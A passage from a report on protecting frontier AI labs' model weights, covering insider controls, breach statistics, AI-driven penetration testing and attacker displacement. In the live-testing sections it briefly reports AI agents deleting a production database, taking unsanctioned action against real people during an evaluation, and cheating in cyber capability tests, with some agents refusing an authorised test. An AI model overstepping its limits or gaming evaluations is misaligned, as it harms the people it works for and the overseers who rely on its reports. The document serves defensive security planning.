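A stricter reset procedure is therefore worth some inconvenience. For most staff, a call back and a manager's approval may be enough. For the few hundred people who can reach weights or change other people's permissions, a lab could require an in-person visit. An engineer who loses her security key while travelling might then lose two days of work, although a spare in her luggage would usually prevent this. Staff will be under the most pressure to waive the rule when a senior researcher is locked out just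 before a launch, and attackers know to impersonate that researcher.

### Limiting what one person can take

Under two-person approval, nobody can copy weights, or change who may copy them, until a second person agrees. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required this for access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. But its policy at the time did not commit the company to stopping insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

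A two-person approval rule gives less protection than it would if an attacker had to deceive each person independently. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving any one engineer, so his chance of deceiving two independently is 4%. But once the first engineer is deceived, she will sincerely ask a colleague to approve her request. If colleagues approve such requests 90% of the time, the attacker's chance is 18%. The rule adds little unless the second person checks the reason for the request with someone other than the requester. It also needs to apply to the administrators who maintain the approval system.

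The checking takes time. Suppose a lab has 200 requests a day, each of which takes the approver 5 minutes and delays the requester by 20. That comes to about 83 hours a day, or the working time of ten people, if requesters can do nothing else while they wait. The lab can avoid most of these requests by letting researchers run experiments on a model through an interface that returns results but never the weight files. Researchers who study a model's internals will need more access than that, and they are among those a safety-minded lab least wants to slow down.

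Narrow access would have limited Ding to the documents his own work required, though these might still have been valuable. It limits an outsider with a stolen login in the same way. It works worst for people with broad jobs, such as engineers who repair failed training runs and can't know in advance which systems they will need. A lab can grant them access for a few hours and record what they do with it.

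### Vetting, monitoring and trust

Vetting before hiring works best against false identities. A lab can meet applicants in person, check that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed, and hand over the laptop at the office. Someone who later accepts a bribe or an outside job offer will pass all of these checks. Prosecutors say Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google, when a start-up was trying to recruit him.

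Monitoring can detect a change in behaviour after hiring, and Ding's downloads shortly before he resigned show why departures deserve extra attention. But ordinary researchers also read many documents outside their projects, and they will soon stop if a system flags them for it. Staff who feel watched may move their conversations to private phones, where the lab can see less. They may also hesitate to report mistakes that the security team needs to know about within minutes, such as reading a login code to a stranger.

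Both of the accused engineers are foreign nationals, but if a lab or a government responded by screening by nationality, it would exclude a large part of the workforce and still not stop an American who needs money. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China (38%) than from the United States (37%). Rules that apply equally to everyone with the same access, executives included, are easier to defend to staff and leave fewer exceptions for an attacker to imitate.

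## What breach statistics say about the share of break-ins caused by code flaws

Two large annual reports count break-ins by initial access vector, the method an attacker first used to get in, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Both rank software flaws first. Neither report was designed to measure what a code audit can prevent, so the figures need some adjustment before a lab can use them to estimate that.

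### Verizon's count of 22,000 breaches

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly a hundred organisations contribute cases, including incident response firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

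Exploited vulnerabilities were the first step in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% the year before. Phishing came next at 16%. Credential abuse, previously the most common first step, fell from 22% to 13%, but part of this drop comes from a change in classification. Verizon now separately counts breaches that begin with pretexting, its term for deception in a live exchange such as a phone call. Pretexting accounted for 6%, and some of those cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old rules, credential abuse would have been 16%.

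The rise from 20% to 31% is also hard to interpret because the sample changed. The previous edition covered only 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Verizon has since added contributors and collected more cases in bulk from big extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that uses one flaw against a hundred companies can add a hundred exploit cases to the data.

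The 31% is also calculated without breaches that began with a mistake or an insider's misuse of access, two of the routes that a code audit misses. It is a share of about 20,000 of the 22,600 breaches. If none of the others began with an exploit, the share for all breaches would be about 27%.

Verizon also looked at how quickly more than 13,000 organisations patched the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, and fixed another 58% on only some machines. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon mostly blames the growing number of flaws, since the typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before.

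### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations the company carried out in 2025. Mandiant sees fewer kinds of cases than Verizon's contributors do, but its own staff investigate them and classify them consistently. The report gives separate figures for cloud compromises, in which an attacker got into the victim's cloud environment.

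| First step | All cases | Cloud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit of a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Prior compromise (another group had already broken in) | 10% | Not listed separately |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Web compromise (such as infected websites and malicious adverts) | 8% | Not listed separately |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
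| Third-party compromise (access through another organisation) | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | 9% |

Exploits have been the most common way in overall for six years in a row. Email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6%, while voice phishing rose to second place. In the cloud cases, exploits are the smallest named category.

### Why the cloud cases look so different

Companies that run bought software on their own servers have to patch it themselves, and attackers can often reach it from the internet. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint Server, all business software of this kind. In a cloud service, the provider runs the software and patches it for every customer. An attacker who wants one customer's data will often find it easier to get a login than to exploit a flaw in the service.

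The cloud figures may also undercount code flaws. In 2025 a group stole login tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift application connects to Salesforce, and used them to take data from Salesloft's customers. For those customers, the first step was a third-party compromise, however the group got into Salesloft. A break-in that began with a bug at a supplier can therefore be left out of the exploit count. But the customer couldn't have found that bug by auditing its own code.

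A few campaigns also strongly influence the statistics. Mandiant links the voice phishing cases to two groups that spent much of the year calling employees and help desks. If police had arrested both groups in January, the cloud figures might be quite different.

Most of a frontier lab's daily work resembles that of the cloud victims. Its staff use hosted email, chat and code repositories and log in through an identity provider, and many of its models run on rented machines. Mandiant also found evidence of data theft, which labs fear most, in 59% of the cloud cases, compared with 40% of all cases.

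However, thieves in many of the cloud cases took customer records, which a single deceived employee could expose. Model weights should be behind several more barriers. A lab also uses purchased network equipment, its own servers and perhaps whole data centres, for which the overall figures are a better guide. The cloud column is probably a better guide to an attacker's first step into a lab, but it is less useful for predicting how the attacker would get from there to the weights.

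### An upper bound on what an audit could prevent

If a perfect audit had removed every flaw that attackers used to get in, and those attackers had then given up instead of trying something else, the only break-ins left would be those that didn't begin with an exploit. These make up 68% of all Mandiant's cases and 94% of its cloud cases. Verizon's figure for break-ins that began with an exploit is 31%, which leaves 69%.

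These bounds depend on Mandiant's definition of an exploit, which covers only flaws with an official CVE number. A bug in software that only the lab runs normally doesn't get one, because CVE numbers exist so that a product's many users can refer to the same flaw. Mandiant puts SQL injection, the kind of attack that worked on the order-lookup service described earlier, under "other", although an audit of a lab's own code is meant to find the flaws that allow it.

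A more generous bound therefore assumes that every case under "other" also began with a flaw that an audit could have removed. This certainly counts too many cases, since the category includes guessed passwords and tricks that persuade people to run malicious commands. Even so, 55% of all cases and 85% of cloud cases would remain. Some of the prior compromises may also have begun with an exploit, used by the group that broke in first. If all of them did, 45% of all cases would still remain.

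### Why the real effect is smaller

No lab could prevent every exploit-led break-in by auditing code. If *e* is the share of all break-ins that start with an exploit, and *f* is the fraction of those that the lab's audit could prevent, the share of break-ins left is 1 − *e* × *f*. The table shows this share for several values of *f*, listed in the first column. These values are illustrative because neither Verizon nor Mandiant measures *f*.

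| Exploit-led break-ins an audit prevents | All cases left | Cloud cases left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 25% | 92% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 99.4% |

The best clue to the true value of *f* is Verizon's remark, in its discussion of suppliers, that most of its exploit cases involved flaws in a vendor's product. If a lab can't read or repair that product, *f* is below one half. For the same reason, a lab's audit would not reach any of the top three flaws on Mandiant's list.

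Some widely used products are open source, which raises *f* a little. In December 2025, several groups began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in part of React, an open-source toolkit for building websites. A lab that used this part of React could have found the flaw with its own models and patched its copy before the attacks began.

In many other cases, the flaw was already known and a patch existed. Verizon's research partners tracked how often attackers tried the flaws on CISA's list. Nearly half were under attack almost every day, and 80% of those had been in the public CVE database since before 2024. These figures count attempted attacks rather than successful break-ins, but attackers would have little reason to keep trying old flaws if everyone had fixed them. A company with old, unpatched flaws needs to install updates faster, and finding more flaws would only lengthen its list of repairs.

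*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, estimates that the first attack on a flaw now comes on average seven days before its patch, but other attackers often follow. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. For SharePoint, at least two groups attacked before the patches and three more after them. Quick patching would have stopped the later attacks, but the early victims needed some other defence, such as keeping the server off the open internet.

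A frontier lab probably installs patches faster than the median organisation in Verizon's data. It should therefore suffer fewer break-ins through old flaws, and zero-days should make up a larger share of the exploits that work against it. This makes auditing the lab's own code more valuable, but such an audit does not address zero-days in closed products.

### How far the data can be trusted for this purpose

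Both datasets' percentages exclude cases in which investigators couldn't determine how the attacker got in. These cases may differ from the rest, because some methods leave more evidence than others. A phone call to a help desk leaves a witness and usually a record of the reset, but an exploit on a network device may leave almost nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first step is unknown in 30% of cases and that half of those began with an exploit. Mandiant's true exploit share would then be 0.7 × 32% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 37%, and the upper bound would leave 63% of cases instead of 68%.

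The stolen credentials category has a similar problem. Mandiant typically uses this category when the earliest evidence is an attacker logging in with a valid password. If the attacker got that password through a software flaw and the traces are gone, the flaw won't appear in the figures.

These percentages describe only the first step of a break-in, but an audit can also remove a flaw that an intruder would need at a later step. In that respect, the "upper bound" could understate what an audit prevents.

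Verizon provides some evidence about the later steps of a breach. Credential abuse was the first step in only 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. Exploits occurred at some point in 32%, hardly more than the 31% that began with one. Intruders who are already inside therefore seem to rely much more on logins than on new exploits. The comparison is rough, because the two exploit figures come from slightly different sets of breaches and investigators may record later steps less carefully. Most victims also guard their data less heavily than a lab should guard its weights. At a lab, an intruder who finds no usable login at the last barrier may have to look for a bug.

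The share of break-ins attributed to exploits varies widely by industry and region. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports 20% in healthcare, 22% in finance, 34% in education and 38% in manufacturing. Mandiant reports 28% in the Americas and 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. With differences this large, a global average of 32% could easily be wrong by ten points or more for a handful of AI companies, most of them in the United States.

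Many of the attackers in these statistics also differ from a group that wants one particular lab's weights. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and a ransomware gang can choose whichever companies have left a way in. A group targeting one lab has to use whatever works against that lab, perhaps after months of preparation. Its first step may therefore be one that is rare in the statistics, such as getting someone hired there.

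Breaches by the most capable attackers, such as state operations, are the most likely to be missing from the statistics. Verizon acknowledges that its data is less likely to include classified breaches, and that many victims don't know they were breached. Even in the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, the intruder had typically gone undetected for about four months.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions in which spies installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network devices and other equipment that security software can't monitor. These intrusions went undiscovered for 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they no longer have a record of how the intruder got in. If spies use exploits more often than criminals do, as their interest in network devices suggests, then exploits cause a larger share of break-ins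 than the statistics show. But these devices usually run closed code, so a lab's audit couldn't prevent most of the exploits missing from the statistics.

The Verizon and Mandiant breach data predate the 2026 AI models. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon had largely finished its report by then. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) therefore attributes the rise in exploits to slow patching, not to attackers' use of AI to find flaws. Mandiant likewise doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches.

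Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 accounts that it had acted against for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and February 2026. When these users sought AI help with getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost all the techniques were well known. Under 2.5% were rare, meaning that at most one known hacking tool used them.

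Models that find thousands of zero-days could raise the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit if attackers get them and victims patch slowly, or lower it if software makers use them first. The 2025 figures can't show which is happening. Next year's reports will cover the first months in which attackers and software makers both had such models, but will have the same gaps as this year's.

### Two fair readings of the same numbers

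One argument for investing in code security is that software flaws are the largest single cause of break-ins in both datasets. In Mandiant's, they are almost three times as common as the next cause. They also exceed all the phishing categories combined, which total 17% for Mandiant and 22% for Verizon. A flaw can let an attacker in even if no employee makes a mistake, and a single flaw can expose thousands of companies on the same day.

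About two-thirds of break-ins start without an exploit, as do nearly all of the cloud ones, which could be an argument for spending the money elsewhere. Exploits rank first partly because both lists count them as one category but split attacks on people and logins into several. Mandiant's figures for voice phishing, email phishing, stolen credentials and insiders add up to 32%, the same as exploits, and to 68% in the cloud cases. Kutscher concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still result from "fundamental human and systemic failures", a phrase broad enough to include an unpatched server.

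Both readings are correct. The first is a good reason to take software flaws seriously, although the remedy for most of the flaws in these datasets is to install the vendor's patch quickly and keep vulnerable products off the internet. The second matters more to a lab deciding whether a code audit is enough. On these figures it isn't, even under the most generous assumptions about what an audit can find.

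Neither reading shows how likely a particular lab is to suffer a break-in, or how much an audit would reduce that chance. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue points out that the data include only successful attacks that somebody noticed. A method can therefore be rare in the statistics because the defences against it work. Exploits start only 6% of cloud break-ins, perhaps partly because cloud providers put so much effort into finding and fixing their own flaws. Similarly, years of audits may be why a lab has never had a break-in through its code, so that record is no reason to stop auditing.

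## Using AI agents to test live systems as well as code

A lab whose model can audit code can also give the model a login and tell it to break into the lab's running systems. Security firms have long sold this service, called penetration testing, using human testers. AI makes it cheap enough to repeat every week, so defenders can use the same models to test many of the attack routes that a code audit doesn't cover.

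### What a live test adds to an audit

Before a live test, the lab decides where the agent starts and what counts as success. For example, it might give the agent a contractor's login and the goal of fetching a dummy file stored beside the real weights. The lab also forbids some actions, such as deleting data or contacting real employees, and appoints someone who can stop the test. The agent then looks for machines it can reach, checks what its login lets it access, and uses whatever it finds to gain more access.

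The agent attacks the software running on the servers, so it can find an old server that never received an approved patch. It also works with the current permissions and any outside services the lab has connected. In the earlier "nightly" account example, an agent that started with the contractor's login in July could have fetched a checkpoint. Comparing the files with the live settings would have revealed the changed permission, but not that a contractor could exploit it.

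An audit is still better at finding flaws in code that rarely runs. An agent testing the live system may never trigger a faulty routine that runs once a year, but a model reading the source can find it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried both methods on its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate staging copy of the platform with no real data. AISI had models review the source code, gave agents an ordinary researcher's access to the running copy, and had a security researcher direct a model by hand.

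The source code review produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many were exaggerated or described flaws that nobody could exploit. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort them, so this method took the most staff time even though it was the easiest to start. Both kinds of live test found a five-step attack chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the chain for less than £150 in usage costs. A weekly test at that price would cost about £7,800 a year, plus the engineers' time.

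The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which were the same as those on its production platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI agents against ten professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and came second overall. 82% of its reports were valid, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. Two other agent systems, including Claude Code, refused the task. Refusals are less of a problem for a lab that can run its own models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic also lifts some safeguards for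 vetted penetration testers.

Between them, the ten people found 49 different flaws, but nobody found more than 13. If one test finds no way in, a lab therefore can't conclude that there is none. ARTEMIS used 2025 models, and current ones would probably find more.

### What Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to find ways into the lab's internal systems. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed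 advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral notified the software vendors but has not named them publicly.

Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search.

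Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. The company said the researchers had not accessed users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic closed the access paths and informed federal officials. It also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

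*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that the company shut off access the same day. This is good evidence that the monitoring worked to some extent, but the spokesperson said only that it flagged "some" of the activity, and the agents had already reached internal data. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, which is weaker than evidence that nobody did.

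Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws, but the companies also disagree about whether it followed the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke them by not disclosing everything it did, and that it exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that neither account is settled and that Cathedral's report is still a draft. Both companies have an interest in how the break-in is seen, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits if it sounds serious, while Anthropic benefits if it sounds minor.

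Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He called the risk from connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that he also thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

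At least for this team, the software Anthropic bought was easier to get through than the software it wrote. The live test found flaws in the vendors' software that auditing Anthropic's own code would have missed. The case doesn't show that the agents could have reached the weights. But even if the weights were safe, valuable information could still have been exposed, because a chat about an advanced model could contain an algorithmic insight.

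### Results on simulated networks

AISI also measures how well models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

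By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control technology, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. Even so, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since released the weights, so both defenders and attackers can run the model on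 their own machines.

A low success rate matters less if the agent can try again. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.7⁷) of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. At 60% per attempt, it has about a 94% chance in three. A lab should therefore run each test several times before deciding that an attack path is closed.

These networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's because they are small and deliberately vulnerable, and the model starts with access to the network. In July AISI noted that the networks still lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. On a real network, an attacker who needs seven attempts might lose access after the first. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

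The missing defences matter less for an authorised tester, who is allowed to set off alerts. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents can find a chain of weaknesses for a defender than that they could exploit one undetected. AISI's test of its own platform supports this conclusion, because the agents found a chain in a copy of a real system with its detection tools switched on.

### Limits of live testing

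A lab can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on its suppliers' servers, which may also hold other customers' data. It can negotiate testing rights or ask a supplier for a separate test copy, though a large supplier may refuse. The lab can still test its own side of the connection. For example, if a supplier's sales application can read the lab's company chat, the lab can give an AI agent the application's access token and see what an intruder at the supplier could reach.

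**Disruption.** Lin and colleagues warn that even scanning a large network can slow important services, and that some attack techniques can destroy data. In their test, one person watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while the university's IT staff watched the network. Unsupervised agents can do damage quickly. In April a coding agent deleted a small software company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A security-testing agent with the same permissions could do the same. Stopping the cluster in the earlier example, with 80,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, would cost $160,000 an hour, about a thousand times the cost of finding AISI's five-step chain.

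Testing a staging copy avoids most of this risk, but the copy has to match the real system. For example, a copy built from the settings files would lack the "nightly" exception. The lab should therefore build the copy from the live settings, or also run a more restricted test on the real system.

**Agents that break the rules.** iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's evaluations, although AISI found no resulting harm. A lab should therefore enforce a test's limits with network controls rather than rely on the agent's instructions. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone should check that an agent reached its target in a way a real intruder could.

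An AI agent can attack a management controller over the network, and a model can examine the firmware's binary, but neither can test whether a technician might attach a device to a server's memory. A lab could hire people to try to enter its buildings or deceive its help desk. However, even if one help desk employee refuses a test caller, another may later believe a criminal.

As with code audits, finding a flaw is often easier than getting it fixed, and flaws in live systems can be especially hard to assign to a team. If five teams each own one step of an attack chain, each might expect another to fix it. The lab needs one person with the authority to choose which step to remove and to have an agent repeat the attack afterwards. If a supplier owns the faulty step, the lab may have to disconnect the product while it waits for a fix, as Anthropic did.

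### Which routes live testing helps with

A live test can be useful even if it skips the initial break-in. The lab can assume that an attacker has already deceived an employee or breached a supplier, give the agent the access the attacker would have gained, and see how far it gets.

| Route | Does live testing help? |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the lab's own code | Yes. It shows which flaws an intruder can use and whether patches have reached the servers, but misses code that the test never triggers. |
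| Open-source flaws without an official fix | Partly. It shows whether an intruder can reach the flaw and whether isolation works, but the maintainers still have to accept a fix. |
| Malicious packages | Little before installation. Afterwards, it can show which keys and machines a poisoned build job could reach. |
| Suppliers that hold the lab's data | Not on the supplier's own systems without permission. It can test the access that the lab gives the supplier. |
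| Firmware and closed vendor code | Partly. It can test interfaces exposed to the network, but usually only the vendor can fix what it finds. |
| Physical attacks on hardware | No. Somebody has to be in the room. |
| Cloud and identity providers | Little for flaws in the provider's service. It can test the lab's own settings, logs and extra login checks. |
| Misconfiguration and outdated access rights | Yes, more than for any other route, because it tests the permissions currently in force and how they combine. |
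| Deceived staff | Little for the deception itself. It can show what the employee's login opens. |
| Stolen credentials | Yes. It shows whether a stolen password or token still works and what it opens. |
| Insiders | It can't detect a person's intentions, but can show how much one employee could take and whether an alarm would sound. |

A lab can't test every employee's login every week, so it has to choose which ones to test. If 5,000 employees have 60 different roles, testing one login per role at £150 per test would cost £9,000. But two people in the same role may have different access, so the lab should also test the logins of people who have changed teams several times.

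## Whether attackers change routes when code becomes harder to exploit

When one way into a lab becomes harder, attackers may switch to another. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for this kind of switch to a different method or target. If most attackers do this, a lab could fix thousands of flaws in its code and still suffer about as many break-ins as before, because attackers would trick staff over the phone instead of exploiting bugs.

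### The price of the next cheapest route

The argument depends on attackers picking the cheapest route that works. In an invented example, a group can reach a lab's data by exploiting a flaw in the lab's code for $100,000, deceiving the help desk for $150,000 or bribing an employee for $400,000. If the lab's code audit then raises the cost of an exploit tenfold, to $1 million, the group will deceive the help desk instead, and its cost will rise by only half, to $150,000.

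Only the first $50,000 of the $900,000 in added difficulty therefore raised the group's cost. If the lab now also makes the help desk ten times harder to deceive, that cost rises to $400,000, the price of the bribe.

Whether the group switches also depends on what it expects to gain. If the data is worth $120,000, the audit ends the attack because no remaining route would be profitable. If the data is worth $5 million to the group, an extra $50,000 in costs would hardly deter it.

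Economists call this kind of defence a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to compare it with two other cases. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, every builder's effort helps. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only the effort of the builder who did the least counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

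Varian's model describes people who share a defence and are tempted to leave the work to each other, so it doesn't directly describe one lab with many routes of attack. He finds that when a system is only as reliable as its weakest link, it becomes less reliable as more people contribute to it. This probably applies to a lab too, because it depends on many teams and suppliers. Varian also finds that an attacker gives up when their cost of effort, relative to the prize, is higher than the defender's cost relative to what the defender is protecting.

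Böhme and Moore (2010) model attacks on a system's weakest link as a repeated game. In each round, the defender chooses which of 25 threats to guard against. The attacker knows what every attack costs and uses the cheapest one the defender hasn't blocked, provided it is profitable. The defender can block that attack in a later round.

In their example, the cheapest attack is expected to cost $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and the defender loses $25,000 whenever an attack succeeds. A defender who knows all the costs blocks the 11 cheapest attacks at the start. The next would cost $26,000, so an attacker who gains no more than the defender's $25,000 loss has no reason to attack.

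Real defenders are less sure what each attack costs. The table compares a defender who can add defences later with one who can choose them only once.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack | Defences with a single chance | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 9 | 6.1% | 12 | 2.4% |
| High | 7 | 15.7% | 0 | 100% |
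| Very high | 3 | 32.7% | 0 | 100% |

A defender who can add protection later buys less at first and lets attacks reveal the weak spots. Böhme and Moore conclude that this can be rational even though some attacks succeed, because the defender wastes less money on threats that never materialize. With moderate uncertainty, this defender's return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for a defender who can invest only once.

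This might be a sensible way to protect a lab's office systems, but it is a bad way to protect model weights. The defender in the example can lose $25,000 several times and carry on, whereas a lab can't get stolen weights back. Böhme and Moore also leave out the harm that a break-in does to other people, which could be large if someone stole a frontier model.

### What crime prevention studies found

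Police and researchers have worried about displacement for decades, because protecting one street achieves little if the burglars move to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by removing opportunities for it. The review looked for displacement and for the opposite effect, a spread of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the project's target. The table uses the breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

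| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| **All** | **572** | **26%** | **27%** |

Displacement was therefore the exception, and benefits spread to other targets just as often as crime did. In 13 studies with enough data to compare them, the increase in crime in other places was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved. After banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and researchers found no shift to bank robbery.

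These results are only partly reassuring for a lab. The even balance between displacement and a spread of benefits depends on the figures for location, and distance matters much less to a hacker than to a burglar. Excluding those figures, the evaluations found displacement in 28% of 300 examinations and a spread of benefits in 17%. The closest match to an attacker switching from exploits to phone calls is a change of tactics, which researchers examined only 49 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that studies can miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

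### Card fraud after the introduction of chips

Payment cards are a closer comparison because banks closed a technical route that professional criminals were using. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. When British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, fraud inside the country fell sharply, according to American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections*.

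But the cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals copied those and withdrew cash from foreign machines that didn't check the chip. They also bought things online and by phone, where a chip gave no protection. Losses from these purchases grew by 37% in one year. Böhme and Moore write that the banks had expected fraud with lost and stolen cards to fall, but hadn't expected criminals to change tactics so quickly.

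Total British losses from card, cheque and online banking fraud fell from £563 million in 2004 to £491 million in 2006, then rose to £704 million in 2008, so for a while criminals more than made up for what chip cards had cost them. By 2011, losses had dropped to £411 million. An Atlanta Fed study described by Digital Transactions found that remote card fraud in Britain, France and Australia also rose sharply after the change to chips and later eased.

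The shift in methods has lasted. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses from counterfeit cards at £4.7 million in 2025 and losses from remote purchases at £423.5 million. Banks added one-time passcodes to online payments, and criminals now trick customers into revealing them. The codes still helped by lowering the average loss from remote purchase fraud, which fell from £300 to £132 per case between 2016 and 2025, although the number of cases more than doubled. Overall card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending.

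The American evidence is mixed. Chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that over the same period in-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, which looks like clear displacement.

The Kansas City Fed tracked debit card fraud over a longer period and found no surge. On the main networks, remote fraud had already risen from 14.3 cents per $100 of remote spending in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before most people had chip cards. It then rose by only about 2 cents from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2017 to 2019. Because remote fraud was already growing, comparing only 2015 and 2016 can't show how much of the growth chip cards caused.

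The Kansas City Fed suggests two reasons why American criminals may have had little incentive to switch to online fraud. First, shops still accepted magnetic stripes and often didn't require a PIN, so the old methods still worked. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the counterfeit fraud rate for debit cards on the main networks had not fallen. Second, American banks and retailers had built defences against online fraud before the chips arrived, whereas many other countries added them afterwards.

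This suggests that attackers will switch routes most if an audit of a lab's code removes the flaws they use and the next route is poorly defended. The lab should therefore tighten its help desk's procedures during the audit, before attackers start calling.

### From phishing emails to phone calls

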